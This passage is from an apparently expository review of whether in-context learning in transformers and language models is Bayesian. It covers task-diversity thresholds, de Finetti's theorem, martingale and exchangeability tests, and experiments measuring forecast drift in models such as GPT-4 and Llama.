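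The network was trained to minimize squared error, which is lowest on average when each prediction equals the posterior mean. The weighted average over the list achieves that minimum for any M, so the ideal learner would always use it. With up to about 64 tasks, the network matched this average and performed poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the ideal learner would.

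Raventós and colleagues then added training data without adding tasks. More data moved the network away from ridge regression below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to it above that threshold. The move closer happened even though a lower training loss was attainable. The base training run had 128 million sequences, so even with 32,768 tasks, each task appeared about 3,900 times.

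Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had simply failed to tell so many tasks apart. They built a predictor that blurred each task on the list into a small Gaussian cloud, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed this predictor. A general bias towards ridge regression does not explain the result either. When the researchers drew the list from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the network approached the best predictor for that distribution instead. It had apparently learned the shape of the distribution from which the tasks were drawn.

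The "non-Bayesian" in the title means non-Bayesian relative to the training prior, the distribution of tasks in the training data. Ridge regression makes exactly the predictions that a Bayesian with a Gaussian prior would make. A network above the threshold therefore has an *effective prior* (the prior whose Bayesian predictions match the network's) that differs from the training prior. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while greater depth or width raised it in small networks. Two networks trained on the same list of tasks can therefore have different effective priors.

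These comparisons use only the network's average prediction, which does not determine the prior. Aswadi and colleagues give an example in which a Gaussian prior and a prior with a spike at zero give the same average prediction after one observation, but one forecast has a single peak and the other has two. They therefore had trained networks generate long continuations and estimated the hidden task from each one to get a distribution over tasks. The shift from the list to the broader prior also appeared in these distributions.

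### Loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same shift in three settings: linear regression, a classification task, and drawing coloured balls from urns. They use "memorising predictor" for the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the training list, and "generalising predictor" for the one with the broader prior. For an urn, the memorising predictor compares the draws so far with every urn in the training set. The generalising predictor adds one to each colour's count and uses the resulting proportions as its prediction.

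With a moderate number of tasks, networks often resembled the generalising predictor early in training and the memorising one later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a trade-off. The memorising predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. They model the network's forecast as an average of the two predictors' forecasts, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising one, where

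η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss, and ΔC is its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training, when N is small, the complexity term outweighs the loss term, which favours the generalising predictor. As N grows, the loss term can become the larger of the two and favour memorising. Adding tasks increases ΔC and delays the switch to memorising more than proportionally.

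The model has three fitted parameters, α, γ and an exponent β inside the complexity term. With one set of values for every 11 training runs, it explained 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions and matched 92% of their classifications. That is impressive for so few parameters, although the complexity measure is rough. In three classification conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the estimated size of the generalising predictor by five to get a good fit. Some networks trained with a constant learning rate also levelled off before memorising as fully as the model predicts.

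Wurgaft and colleagues call this a hierarchical Bayesian model, but the weight on each predictor depends only on training and stays fixed while the network processes a prompt. A Bayesian who was unsure whether a task came from the list would revise that weight after every example. If the memorising predictor's list contains one coin, with a 90% chance of heads, and the generalising predictor has a uniform prior over the chance of heads, then fixing each weight at one half gives heads then tails a probability of 0.70 × 0.217, or about 15%, and tails then heads a probability of 0.30 × 0.617, or about 18.5%. No prior over coins can produce this difference, because any given coin makes both orders equally likely. Where the formula gives both predictors substantial weight, it therefore describes a network with no single task prior. The problem is minor for most of the trained networks, which were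 close to one predictor or the other.

A network above the threshold may not keep its broader prior permanently. Raventós and colleagues found no reversal in small networks after two million training steps, but Wurgaft and colleagues argue that such networks are still drifting towards memorisation. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the network approached both predictors, but the memorising one faster. In the urn setting, when they trained for up to ten million steps with a falling learning rate, they found a late switch to memorising with as many as 512 urns.

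Recent theory gives some support to both sides. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses documents generated from a limited number of topics and finds that, above a threshold of diversity, the general solution appears first and a specialised one later replaces it. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. At leading order, the specialised solution's remaining excess loss is DK/(2NT) for D topics, K possible tokens and N documents of T tokens each. With 1,000 topics, 100 possible tokens and ten million tokens of training text, that is 0.005 nats. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes two thresholds. Above the lower one, memorising is only slower than generalising, and more training can reverse the outcome. The higher one probably reflects how many tasks the network has room to store, which more training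 would not change.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Calling it Bayesian risks being an empty claim, because one can often find a prior that fits a set of forecasts after the fact. The regression results avoid this problem because the experimenters fixed both candidate priors before training, and a network could have matched neither.

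### From synthetic tasks to web text

The successes show that transformers can make nearly exact Bayesian forecasts after ordinary training, so the Bayesian account of language models can't be rejected on the grounds that the architecture is incapable of them. The regression results undermine a stronger version of the account, in which a model's prior is the mixture of sources in its training text. If a network trained on 32,768 tasks behaves as if it had a Gaussian prior, knowing exactly what was in a corpus would not be enough to know a language model's prior.

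Web text has no agreed list of tasks. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sort a corpus into tasks or measure their diversity, so nobody can say which side of a threshold a large model is on. A model may be on different sides for different material, for instance memorising famous poems but generalising over shopping lists. Web text also has no obvious counterpart to the Gaussian distribution from which the researchers drew their tasks, because many different broader priors could have produced the same corpus.

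The synthetic prompts also look just like the sequences the network was trained on, each of which contains one complete task in a fixed format. A language model's prompts are often unlike its training text. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether large models trained on natural text develop the structures they found in small ones. Dalal and colleagues tested their tasks on commercial models and found roughly Bayesian behaviour with errors about 55 times larger, but they treat this figure as a rough indication because they had only partial access to the models' probabilities.

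Unfamiliar prompts are still a problem when the prior is known. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million weights only on sequences from randomly generated programs, with no human language. Given a long stretch of Wikipedia in one of six languages, it learned to predict the text from the prompt alone. Its loss fell from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. The prior gives every finite sequence some probability, so a correct Bayesian forecast exists at each point, but nobody has a practical way to compute it. Wikipedia articles are also rare under that prior, so training did little to make the network match the correct forecast on them. We therefore can't tell from the low loss whether the network predicts real text by following the prior it was trained on.

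## When do a model's predictions imply a prior?

We can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with a prior even when nobody can compute the correct Bayesian forecast. About a century ago, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti found a condition under which forecasts imply a prior. The condition involves only the forecasts, not hidden parameters, so it applies to any forecaster, including a network whose workings nobody understands.

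### De Finetti's theorem

In an exchangeable sequence of three coin tosses, HHT, HTH and THH have the same probability, because reordering the items changes nothing. A sequence is infinitely exchangeable if it can go on for ever and this holds at every length. De Finetti's theorem says that an infinitely exchangeable sequence behaves as if somebody had drawn a hidden parameter θ from a prior π, then drawn every item independently from the distribution that θ specifies:

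P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ) dπ(θ), for every n

For a coin, θ is the chance of heads, and a sequence with h heads and t tails has probability ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dπ(θ), where π is the prior. With a uniform prior, HHT has probability 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. By the theorem, only one prior fits the probabilities assigned to an infinite sequence of flips, but a prompt has finitely many items, so several priors may fit the probabilities assigned to it.

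Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, describe an observer who watches draws from an urn of two colours and considers their order uninformative. The theorem represents this observer as if they thought the urn's composition came from a random draw, although it is actually fixed but unknown. The prior π describes uncertainty about something observable in principle. In an exchangeable sequence of coin tosses, the proportion of heads and the forecasts settle at the same value in the long run, and π is the distribution of that value before the first toss.

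The sequence has to be infinite because short sequences can be exchangeable without any such prior. Suppose a forecaster is certain that two tosses will produce exactly one head, and gives HT and TH a probability of 1/2 each. These predictions are exchangeable because reordering the tosses doesn't change the probabilities. But a coin with chance θ of heads gives HT a probability of θ(1 − θ), which is never more than 1/4, so no prior over θ can give HT a probability of 1/2.

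### Three coin predictors

Three simple forecasting rules show how a forecaster can meet or miss de Finetti's condition. Each works like an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". The forecast is the proportion of heads balls. After each toss, new balls go in:

- Laplace's rule adds one ball that matches the result, so the forecast of heads after n tosses is (heads + 1)/(n + 2).
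- The halfway rule adds enough matching balls to double the contents of the urn. The forecast therefore moves halfway to 1 after heads and halfway to 0 after tails.
- The reversal rule adds one ball of the opposite kind, so the forecast of heads is (tails + 1)/(n + 2). Heads becomes more likely after a run of tails, as in the gambler's fallacy.

| Rule | Forecast of heads after HHHT | Average forecast one toss later | P(HHT) | P(THH) |
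| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Halfway | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.047 | 0.078 |
| Reversal | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.125 | 0.167 |

Laplace's rule is exchangeable and implies a uniform prior. After three heads in four tosses, it gives heads a probability of 4/6, or 2/3. If the fifth toss is heads, the forecast rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 4/7. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, which is 2/3 again. New data will move the forecast, but the change the forecaster should expect on average is zero.

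### The martingale property

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A forecaster has the martingale property if, after any data, the forecast for every later item is the same as the forecast for the next one:

P(Xₙ₊ₖ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(Xₙ₊₁ = x | x₁, …, xₙ), for all n and all k ≥ 1

Berti, Pratelli and Rigo named such sequences conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.) in *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables* (2004). Every exchangeable sequence is c.i.d., because swapping item n + 1 with any later item leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the two items have the same forecast given the first n.

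Predictions can pass the martingale check without being exchangeable, as the halfway rule shows. If the rule's current forecast of heads is p, its average forecast one toss later is p × (p + 1)/2 + (1 − p) × p/2, which simplifies to p, so it passes the check after any data. But it gives HHT a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/8, or 0.047, and THH a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 5/8, or 0.078, so it is not exchangeable. After three heads and a tail, its forecast of heads ranges from 0.47 if the tail came last to 0.91 if the tail came first.

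Statisticians call this rule exponential smoothing, and it makes sense for someone who thinks that recent results are more informative than old ones. A sequence is stationary if any pattern has the same probability wherever in the sequence it occurs. The halfway rule fails this condition, because the chance that two neighbouring tosses differ is 25% for the first and second toss, 19% for the second and third, and keeps falling. A sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is both c.i.d. and stationary.

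Reading the tosses in a different order also shows that the halfway rule doesn't make them exchangeable. Berti and colleagues proved that a sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is still c.i.d. after every finite reordering. Under the halfway rule, if we learn only that the second toss was heads, the chance that the first was heads is 3/4, while the chance that the third will be heads is 13/16.

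Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that are together equivalent to exchangeability: the forecast must not depend on the order of past items, and the next two items must be interchangeable. For a coin, the second condition is equivalent to the martingale property, because the forecasts for the next two tosses agree exactly when heads-then-tails is as likely as tails-then-heads. The halfway rule meets this condition, but its forecasts depend on past order. The reversal rule uses only the counts, so it meets the first condition, but it fails the second. After HHHT, it gives heads-then-tails a probability of 5/21 and tails-then-heads 6/21.

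Therefore, even if a model gives the same forecast for every ordering of the examples in a prompt, it may not have a prior. In *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference*, Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues (2026) point out that a set of forecasts induces a prior only if the whole sequence they define is exchangeable or has a related symmetry. In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) try to enforce both conditions when they estimate a language model's uncertainty, by averaging its forecasts over shuffled prompts and rejecting hypothetical extra examples that would shift the average forecast too far.

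In most prompts the items are pairs, such as a person and a nationality, and the property then concerns the answer to a fixed question. For example, if a prompt ends with "Marie Curie was", a model could answer immediately or generate ten more people with nationalities before answering. The generated examples add no outside information, so if the examples are exchangeable, the answer's probabilities should be the same on average either way.

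A check of only the average forecasts before any tosses can easily miss a violation of the martingale property. The reversal rule treats heads and tails alike, so its average forecast at that point is 1/2 for every position. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore also derive a check on how generated items vary together. Under the reversal rule, the first and second tosses are both heads with probability 0.167, but the first and third are both heads with probability 0.208. The martingale property requires these probabilities to be equal.

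### The martingale posterior

De Finetti's theorem shows how forecasts imply a prior in theory, and *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) gives a procedure for computing what they imply. The paper treats uncertainty about a parameter as uncertainty about unseen data, since anyone with the complete record of a coin's tosses would know its long-run frequency of heads. Starting from some observed tosses, the procedure draws the next toss from the forecast, adds it to the data, draws another from the updated forecast, and continues for a long time. This step is called predictive resampling. The proportion of heads at the end is one sample of the long-run frequency, and many repetitions give a distribution called the martingale posterior, which describes what the forecaster implies about that frequency given the observed tosses.

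With Laplace's rule after HHHT, the final frequencies follow the density 20θ³(1 − θ), which is exactly the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from a uniform prior. About 81% of the runs end with a frequency above one half. The procedure always returns the ordinary posterior when the forecasts come from a prior over independent draws, but it can be run without specifying that prior. This makes it attractive for studying a language model, which can generate continuations but cannot output a distribution over θ.

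The next-item forecast alone would not be enough to determine the prior. Before the first toss, Laplace's rule and the halfway rule both give heads a probability of 1/2, but Laplace's rule implies that every long-run frequency is equally likely, while the halfway rule implies that the coin will end up always landing heads or always landing tails. The halfway rule's forecast can settle only at 0 or 1, because at any other value the next toss would move it substantially. Of the runs that continue from HHHT under this rule, 47% end in unbroken heads and 53% in unbroken tails. Falck and colleagues similarly observe that a language model's long generated sequences can be used to tell how much of the uncertainty is about the source and how much is plain randomness, while single forecasts cannot.

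*Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) states that the martingale property is sufficient for this procedure to work, so the procedure works for the halfway rule even though that rule is not exchangeable. However, the resulting distribution is not a prior in de Finetti's sense. If it were, the forecaster would believe from the outset that the coin always lands the same way, and HHT would have a probability of zero. The halfway rule gives HHT a probability of 0.047, and gives a 42% chance that the coin changes sides at least once. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes exchangeable forecasts, which imply a hidden variable with a prior and a likelihood, from c.i.d. forecasts, which imply one with a martingale posterior, a more general object.

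A c.i.d. sequence becomes exchangeable in the limit, so some of the literature treats the gap as minor. Falck and colleagues note that the c.i.d. property can ensure that generated items are exchangeable once a model has seen enough data. Dreassi and colleagues think that statisticians read too much into such limits. They give an example of a sequence that is exchangeable in the limit but whose running average never converges. That sequence is not c.i.d., so it does not refute the weaker claim about c.i.d. sequences. For prompts with a few dozen items, a result about the limit helps little without some idea of how quickly the forecasts approach it.

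Predictive resampling does not reveal when the martingale property fails. If we apply it to the reversal rule after HHHT, the average forecast for heads rises from 0.333 to 0.381, then 0.411, and approaches 0.5. In every sufficiently long run, about half the flips are heads. Someone who took this result for a posterior would conclude that the forecaster is certain the coin is fair, even though its forecast for heads after HHHT was one third.

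### What a failure rules out

The reversal rule may look incoherent, since it expects its own forecast to rise. But consider what it says about the sixth toss alone. After HHHT, the probability of heads on that toss is

P(X₆ = H | HHHT) = 1/3 × 2/7 + 2/3 × 3/7 = 8/21

which is 0.381. This is the average of the forecasts that the rule might make for the sixth toss after seeing the fifth. By the chain rule, any next-token model's probabilities for one fixed position always average out in this way. What can fail is equality between positions. The reversal rule gives heads 0.333 on the fifth toss and 0.381 on the sixth. A bookmaker who used it would charge more for a bet on heads at the sixth toss than at the fifth, and no combination of bets could guarantee that bookmaker a loss.

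A forecaster can fail a test of the martingale property badly while using Bayes' rule to update an explicit prior. Suppose that a sequence of tosses comes either from a fair coin or from a machine that strictly alternates after a random first result, with equal prior probability. After HTH, the alternating machine is four times as likely as the fair coin, so Bayes' rule gives tails a probability of 0.9 on the fourth toss and 0.1 on the fifth. This forecaster fails the test even though its updates are correct. Falck and colleagues, who report failures of the martingale property in several language models, therefore go too far when they say that a model that violates it is not following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning. They also say that such a model creates knowledge out of nothing when its own samples shift its forecasts, but the forecaster in this example gets its knowledge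 from its prior and the observed tosses.

Falck and colleagues correctly prove a narrower result. A forecaster has a prior over sources that produce independent draws if and only if its forecasts are exchangeable. Exchangeability requires the martingale property, so a forecaster that violates it has no prior of that type. Such a forecaster could still have a prior over sources with some memory or order, such as the alternating machine.

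How much this matters depends on what the user knows. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to generate the other 50. The trial is designed so that the order of the patients means nothing. If the model's forecast for patient 51 differs from its forecast for patient 100, its answers depend on an arbitrary numbering, and the company shouldn't rely on them, even if the model's probabilities are consistent with some more complicated prior.

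However, a model with an accurate prior over web text should expect a list of tosses to end eventually and be followed by commentary or another list. Falck and colleagues allow for something like this by supposing that a model may have a small chance of leaving the task at each step. With a 1% chance per item, the probability of having left by the hundredth item is 63%. They therefore test mainly short continuations. A model could fail on a long continuation because it has no stable hypothesis about the coin or because it has a sensible hypothesis about documents, and the martingale test alone can't tell these apart.

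### Which hypotheses?

A failed test leaves other priors open, and no set of forecasts could rule out all of them. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022) base their approach in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* on a theorem by Ionescu-Tulcea, which guarantees that any rule for forecasting the next item from the previous ones defines exactly one distribution over infinite sequences. If that distribution is the only hypothesis, with a prior probability of 1, the forecasts follow trivially from Bayes' rule because there is nothing to update.

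The reversal rule's sequences could also come from two sources with equal prior probability, one that produces the sequences starting with heads and one that produces those starting with tails. This prior and the single-hypothesis prior give identical forecasts, so no observation of the forecaster could favour either.

This explains why statisticians can seem to contradict each other about what counts as Bayesian. To Berti, Dreassi and colleagues, anyone who chooses such a rule directly and forecasts with it is Bayesian, whatever distribution results. Every language model is Bayesian in that sense, so the label doesn't distinguish one model from another. Falck and colleagues use the word to mean that the forecasts come from a prior over independent draws, a condition many forecasters don't meet. The two groups could agree about every forecast a model makes and still disagree about whether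 to call it Bayesian.

A Bayesian claim therefore needs a stated class of hypotheses, and different classes exclude different forecasters. De Finetti's theorem covers independent draws. Fortini and Petrone review similar theorems for other symmetries, including one for Markov chains, where each result's probability depends only on the previous result. Roughly, forecasts imply a prior over Markov chains if they give the same probability to any two sequences that start with the same result and contain the same number of each kind of transition.

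Only one of the two forecasters that failed the martingale test passes this one, which allows for one step of memory. The forecaster who was unsure whether a coin was fair or alternating passes because both sources are Markov chains. The reversal rule fails because it gives HHTH and HTHH different probabilities, 0.050 and 0.067, even though both start with heads and contain one transition each from heads to heads, heads to tails and tails to heads.

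The class of processes that a language model's prior covers affects which experiments are relevant. Xie and colleagues' mixtures of hidden Markov models do not produce exchangeable tokens, so an exact Bayesian with such a mixture as its prior would fail a token-by-token martingale test on ordinary documents. A fair test of a prior over independent draws has to use whole examples as its items, and the prompt has to make clear that their order carries no information.

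## Do large language models pass the martingale test?

Falck and colleagues ran the martingale test on six language models: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models came out between 2020 and 2023, so the results don't cover newer ones. Each item in a sequence was a whole observation, such as a coin toss. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the observations were independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning separate draws from one unchanging source. For example, a prompt described a coin with an unknown chance of landing on 1 and listed the results so far, and the model then continued the list.

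Their example of a half-finished drug trial shows why the test matters in practice. The trial compares a new headache drug with ibuprofen and records whether each patient is free of symptoms after four hours. A language model fills in the missing patients many times, and the company uses the average of these completions to decide whether to stop early. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates patients, the company can't tell how much of the model's uncertainty is about the drug's effect, which more patients would reduce, and how much is about differences between patients, which would remain.

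*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) raises the same concern about simulated populations. If a model invents people one at a time, then before it has invented any of them, its forecast for the 200th person should equal its forecast for the 20th.

### Three statistics

In most experiments, Falck and colleagues had each model generate 200 continuations of a prompt. They then computed two statistics that should be close to zero if the martingale property holds. The first, T₁, is the average result in the first half of a continuation minus the average in the second half. Under the reversal rule, for example, heads becomes less likely after each head. After HHHT, the average probability of heads under this rule is 0.357 over the next two tosses and 0.421 over the two after that, so T₁ would be about −0.064 on continuations of four tosses.

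The second, T₂, checks how results vary together. It is the average of

(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) × zᵢ

over all positions i, where z is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This compares how often a head comes immediately after another head with how often one comes k places later. A model that avoids repeating itself would get a negative score even if its overall share of heads never changed.

T₃ measures uncertainty. Each continuation gives an estimate of the coin's chance of heads, and T₃ is the width of the range that contains the middle half of these estimates. For a Bayesian, this width should shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observed tosses n grows. If the continuations are half as long as the observed data, the range for a fair coin would be about 0.17 wide after 50 tosses and half as wide after 200.

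Falck and colleagues compared the language models' scores on T₁ and T₂ with those of a reference Bayesian forecaster that started from a uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads. They ran the same procedure on the reference forecaster 300 times and counted a language model as failing if its score fell outside the range that covered 95% of the reference scores.

### Coins, bell curves and patients

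The coins had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of landing on 1. After 50 observed tosses, most models stayed within the reference range on continuations of 25 tosses. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed with the 30% and 50% coins. On continuations of 100 tosses, more of the scores fell outside the range. When Falck and colleagues had Llama 2 and Mistral generate 1,000 tosses after 100 observed ones, the share of 1s kept rising. The smaller GPT-3, with 2.7 billion weights, did badly even on short continuations. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 sequences of tosses from random coins improved its scores, but it still failed some of the checks.

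In the second experiment, the prompt listed numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. When the true mean was −1 and the models generated 50 numbers after seeing 100, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. When the true mean was 0, the models often passed if the continuations were short. A pull towards zero would explain this difference, because it would cause drift only when the true mean is not zero. The task is also harder than predicting coin tosses, because each number takes several tokens.

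GPT-3.5's forecasts did not drift, but the numbers it generated had a variance of only 0.71, although the variance stated in the prompt was 1. A Bayesian who accepts the stated variance forecasts with a variance slightly above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the spread of the data. No prior over the mean can bring the variance below 1, so GPT-3.5 was not doing the inference described in the prompt.

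The third experiment used patient records written in words. Half of the patients had a fever, and the chance of having an invented disease was 70% with a fever and 30% without. Falck and colleagues analysed the diagnoses separately for patients with and without fever, so that each group's diagnoses were like repeated tosses of a coin with its own bias. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed from the reference forecaster on continuations half as long as the data.

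Uncertainty also shrank too slowly in some models. With a fair coin, the spread of estimates from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly than the Bayesian rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of observed tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to that rate.

T₃ is less sensitive than the other two statistics. When a continuation is half as long as the data, about two thirds of the variance in the reference forecaster's estimates comes from randomness in the generated tosses, and only a third from uncertainty about the coin. A forecaster that was certain the coin was fair would therefore show the correct rate of shrinkage, and the spread of its estimates would be only about 18% too small. The rate can show that a model's forecasts vary too much, as it did for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but a correct rate is weak evidence that the model represents its uncertainty properly.

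### Is the Bayesian account falsified?

Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. A difference between the model's prior and the reference forecaster's uniform one is a weak explanation for a model's failure, because after enough data all reasonably smooth priors lead to nearly the same posterior, a result known as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. In one of the coin experiments, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favoured a low chance of heads changed the limits of the reference range by only about 0.0001.

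The length of the continuations matters more. By the formula for T₁, the reference range for a fair coin should be about ±0.028 with 200 continuations of 25 tosses, and about ±0.014 with 200 continuations of 100 tosses. A model with a drift of 0.02 between halves would therefore pass with the short continuations and fail with the long ones. Some of the extra failures on long continuations may occur because the test is more sensitive there, though the steady rise over 1,000 tosses looks like a real change in behaviour.

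A model is also more likely to leave the task as a continuation gets longer, so Falck and colleagues relied mainly on short ones. Because the model might still leave the task, they also discarded continuations with unusually high or low averages. This does not make the test unfair to an exchangeable forecaster, because the average of a continuation is the same in any order, and removing extreme averages therefore creates no difference between early and late items. But it could hide a real failure if that failure occurred in the discarded continuations.

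The prompt's claim that the tosses are independent is harder to assess. A base model predicts text, and many of the "random" sequences in its training text were presumably made up by people, who tend to switch between heads and tails too often. Suppose a forecaster thinks a list is equally likely to come from a fair coin or from a person who switches 60% of the time. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would typically shift the odds toward the coin by a factor of only about 2.7, which leaves a 27% chance that a person made up the list. In a long continuation, this forecaster's T₂ score, for tosses far apart, would be about −0.013. Falck and colleagues treat deviations of around 0.002 as acceptable with 50 observations, so this forecaster would clearly fail their test, even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly.

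Language models do seem to avoid repetition in this way. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that when models can see their earlier draws from a uniform distribution, the next draw tends to land away from the last one, which it calls a "repulsive bias". But a belief about human list-makers would not explain why Llama 2 and Mistral drifted towards 1 over long continuations, or why the models failed short Gaussian tests more consistently when the mean was −1 than when it was 0.

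Falck and colleagues' best argument against a hidden prior comes from comparing GPT-3.5's estimates after few and many coin tosses. After few tosses, the estimates were more tightly clustered than the reference forecaster's, which a strong prior belief that the coin was nearly fair could explain. But such a prior should also have kept the estimates tightly clustered after many tosses, and they were more spread out than the reference forecaster's. No single prior over independent tosses would be likely to produce both results.

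Their experiments are therefore good evidence that GPT-3.5 had no ordinary prior over the coin's bias, and that most of the models did not treat Gaussian draws as exchangeable. They do not support the general conclusion that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, because the larger GPT-3 and Mistral mostly passed the short coin tests, and a failure rules out only priors over independent draws.

### Asking the same question again and again

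Kim and colleagues object that random numbers are an artificial task, so they apply the test to question answering, a more typical use of language models. They give a model a multiple-choice question and ask for a list of 100 answers, each drawn independently from the model's own probabilities for the options. The martingale property requires the average forecast for the hundredth answer to match the forecast for the first. Because there are only four or five options, the researchers could read the model's exact probabilities at each step instead of estimating them from samples.

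The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, so both models had been trained further after pretraining. The questions came from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), AI2-ARC (school science) and TinyMMLU (a small sample of a broad exam-style test). In one CommonsenseQA example, Llama's average forecast shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled. Both models showed this early drift across the three sets of questions. Kim and colleagues compare it to the burn-in period of a simulation, whose early output researchers discard because it still reflects the starting point.

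They could shorten the drift by adding "seed" answers to the prompt. To get these, they asked the model the question in the ordinary way several times, in separate chats, and put the answers at the start of the list. Seeding also had a large effect on Llama's accuracy:

| How the researchers obtained the forecast | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary question | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
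| List of answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| List of answers, one seed | 74.0% | 77.8% | 59.2% |
| List of answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |

OLMo-3-7B followed the same pattern. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 75% with an ordinary question, 57% with an unseeded list and 73% with five seeds. Adding five seeds also raised the larger OLMo-3.1-32B's accuracy from 56% to 75%. In a preliminary experiment, the larger model wrote repeated solutions to mathematics and science problems. The semantic embeddings of these solutions also drifted at first and then became more stable.

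### Training the drift away

Generating long lists takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to give the settled forecast immediately. Their self-consistency loss compares forecasts at two positions in the list. During training, the model generates several continuations, and the program averages the model's forecasts across them at an earlier position and a later one, up to the sixth. It then holds the later average fixed and adjusts the weights to bring the earlier average closer to it.

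For two options, suppose that the earlier forecast gives option A a probability of 0.9 and the later average gives it 0.7. The loss is the cross-entropy between them:

−0.7 × ln(0.9) − 0.3 × ln(0.1) ≈ 0.76

If training lowers the earlier forecast to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.61, its minimum for that target. Kim and colleagues prove that if the KL divergence between forecasts at every pair of positions is at most ε, the remaining violation of the martingale property is at most proportional to √ε. But they trained on only the first six positions, where they had seen most of the drift.

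Fine-tuning greatly reduced drift in both models. The training questions all came from CommonsenseQA, but drift also fell on the other two sets, so the models had not just memorised stable answers to particular questions. Adding seeds to the fine-tuned models reduced drift further.

This loss does not depend on the correct answer. A model would have no drift if it gave every option the same probability at every position, or if it always gave the same wrong answer with certainty. Reducing drift therefore need not improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kim and colleagues measured calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. With five seeds, fine-tuned Llama had an error of 0.067 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.107 for ordinary questioning. The fine-tuned models had lower errors than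 ordinary questioning in all six combinations of model and question set, though the difference for OLMo on AI2-ARC was negligible.

The results for log loss were less consistent. These are Llama's average losses in nats, with the loss from giving every option equal probability for comparison:

| Forecast | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary question | 3.04 | 2.45 | 5.49 |
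| Equal probabilities | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| List with five seeds | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1.27 |

Llama's ordinary forecasts did worse than equal probabilities on every set, even though its top answer was usually right. On CommonsenseQA it was wrong on 22% of questions, and a log loss of 3.04 means it gave the correct option a probability of roughly one in a million on those questions. Almost any method that spread out its probabilities would have lowered the loss, so the improvement is not good evidence that the settled forecasts are closer to a belief. On two of the three sets, the fine-tuned model had a higher loss than the original model with five seeds. Fine-tuned OLMo with five seeds had a higher loss than ordinary questioning on all three.

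Less drift did not always mean better calibration. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's forecasts became more stable with more seeds, but its calibration error rose from 0.127 with no seeds to 0.152 with one and 0.197 with five. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property is necessary for valid Bayesian inference but does not guarantee calibration.

### Does settling reveal a belief or create one?

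Kim and colleagues describe the settled forecast as the model's true belief, which the model fails to express at the start of the list. The accuracy figures make this hard to accept. If the settled forecast from an unseeded list is Llama's true belief, then Llama believes the right answer to only half of the CommonsenseQA questions, yet picks the right answer to 78% of them when asked directly. A list with five seeds settles on different forecasts from an unseeded list, and we can't tell which are the model's beliefs just from the fact that they settle.

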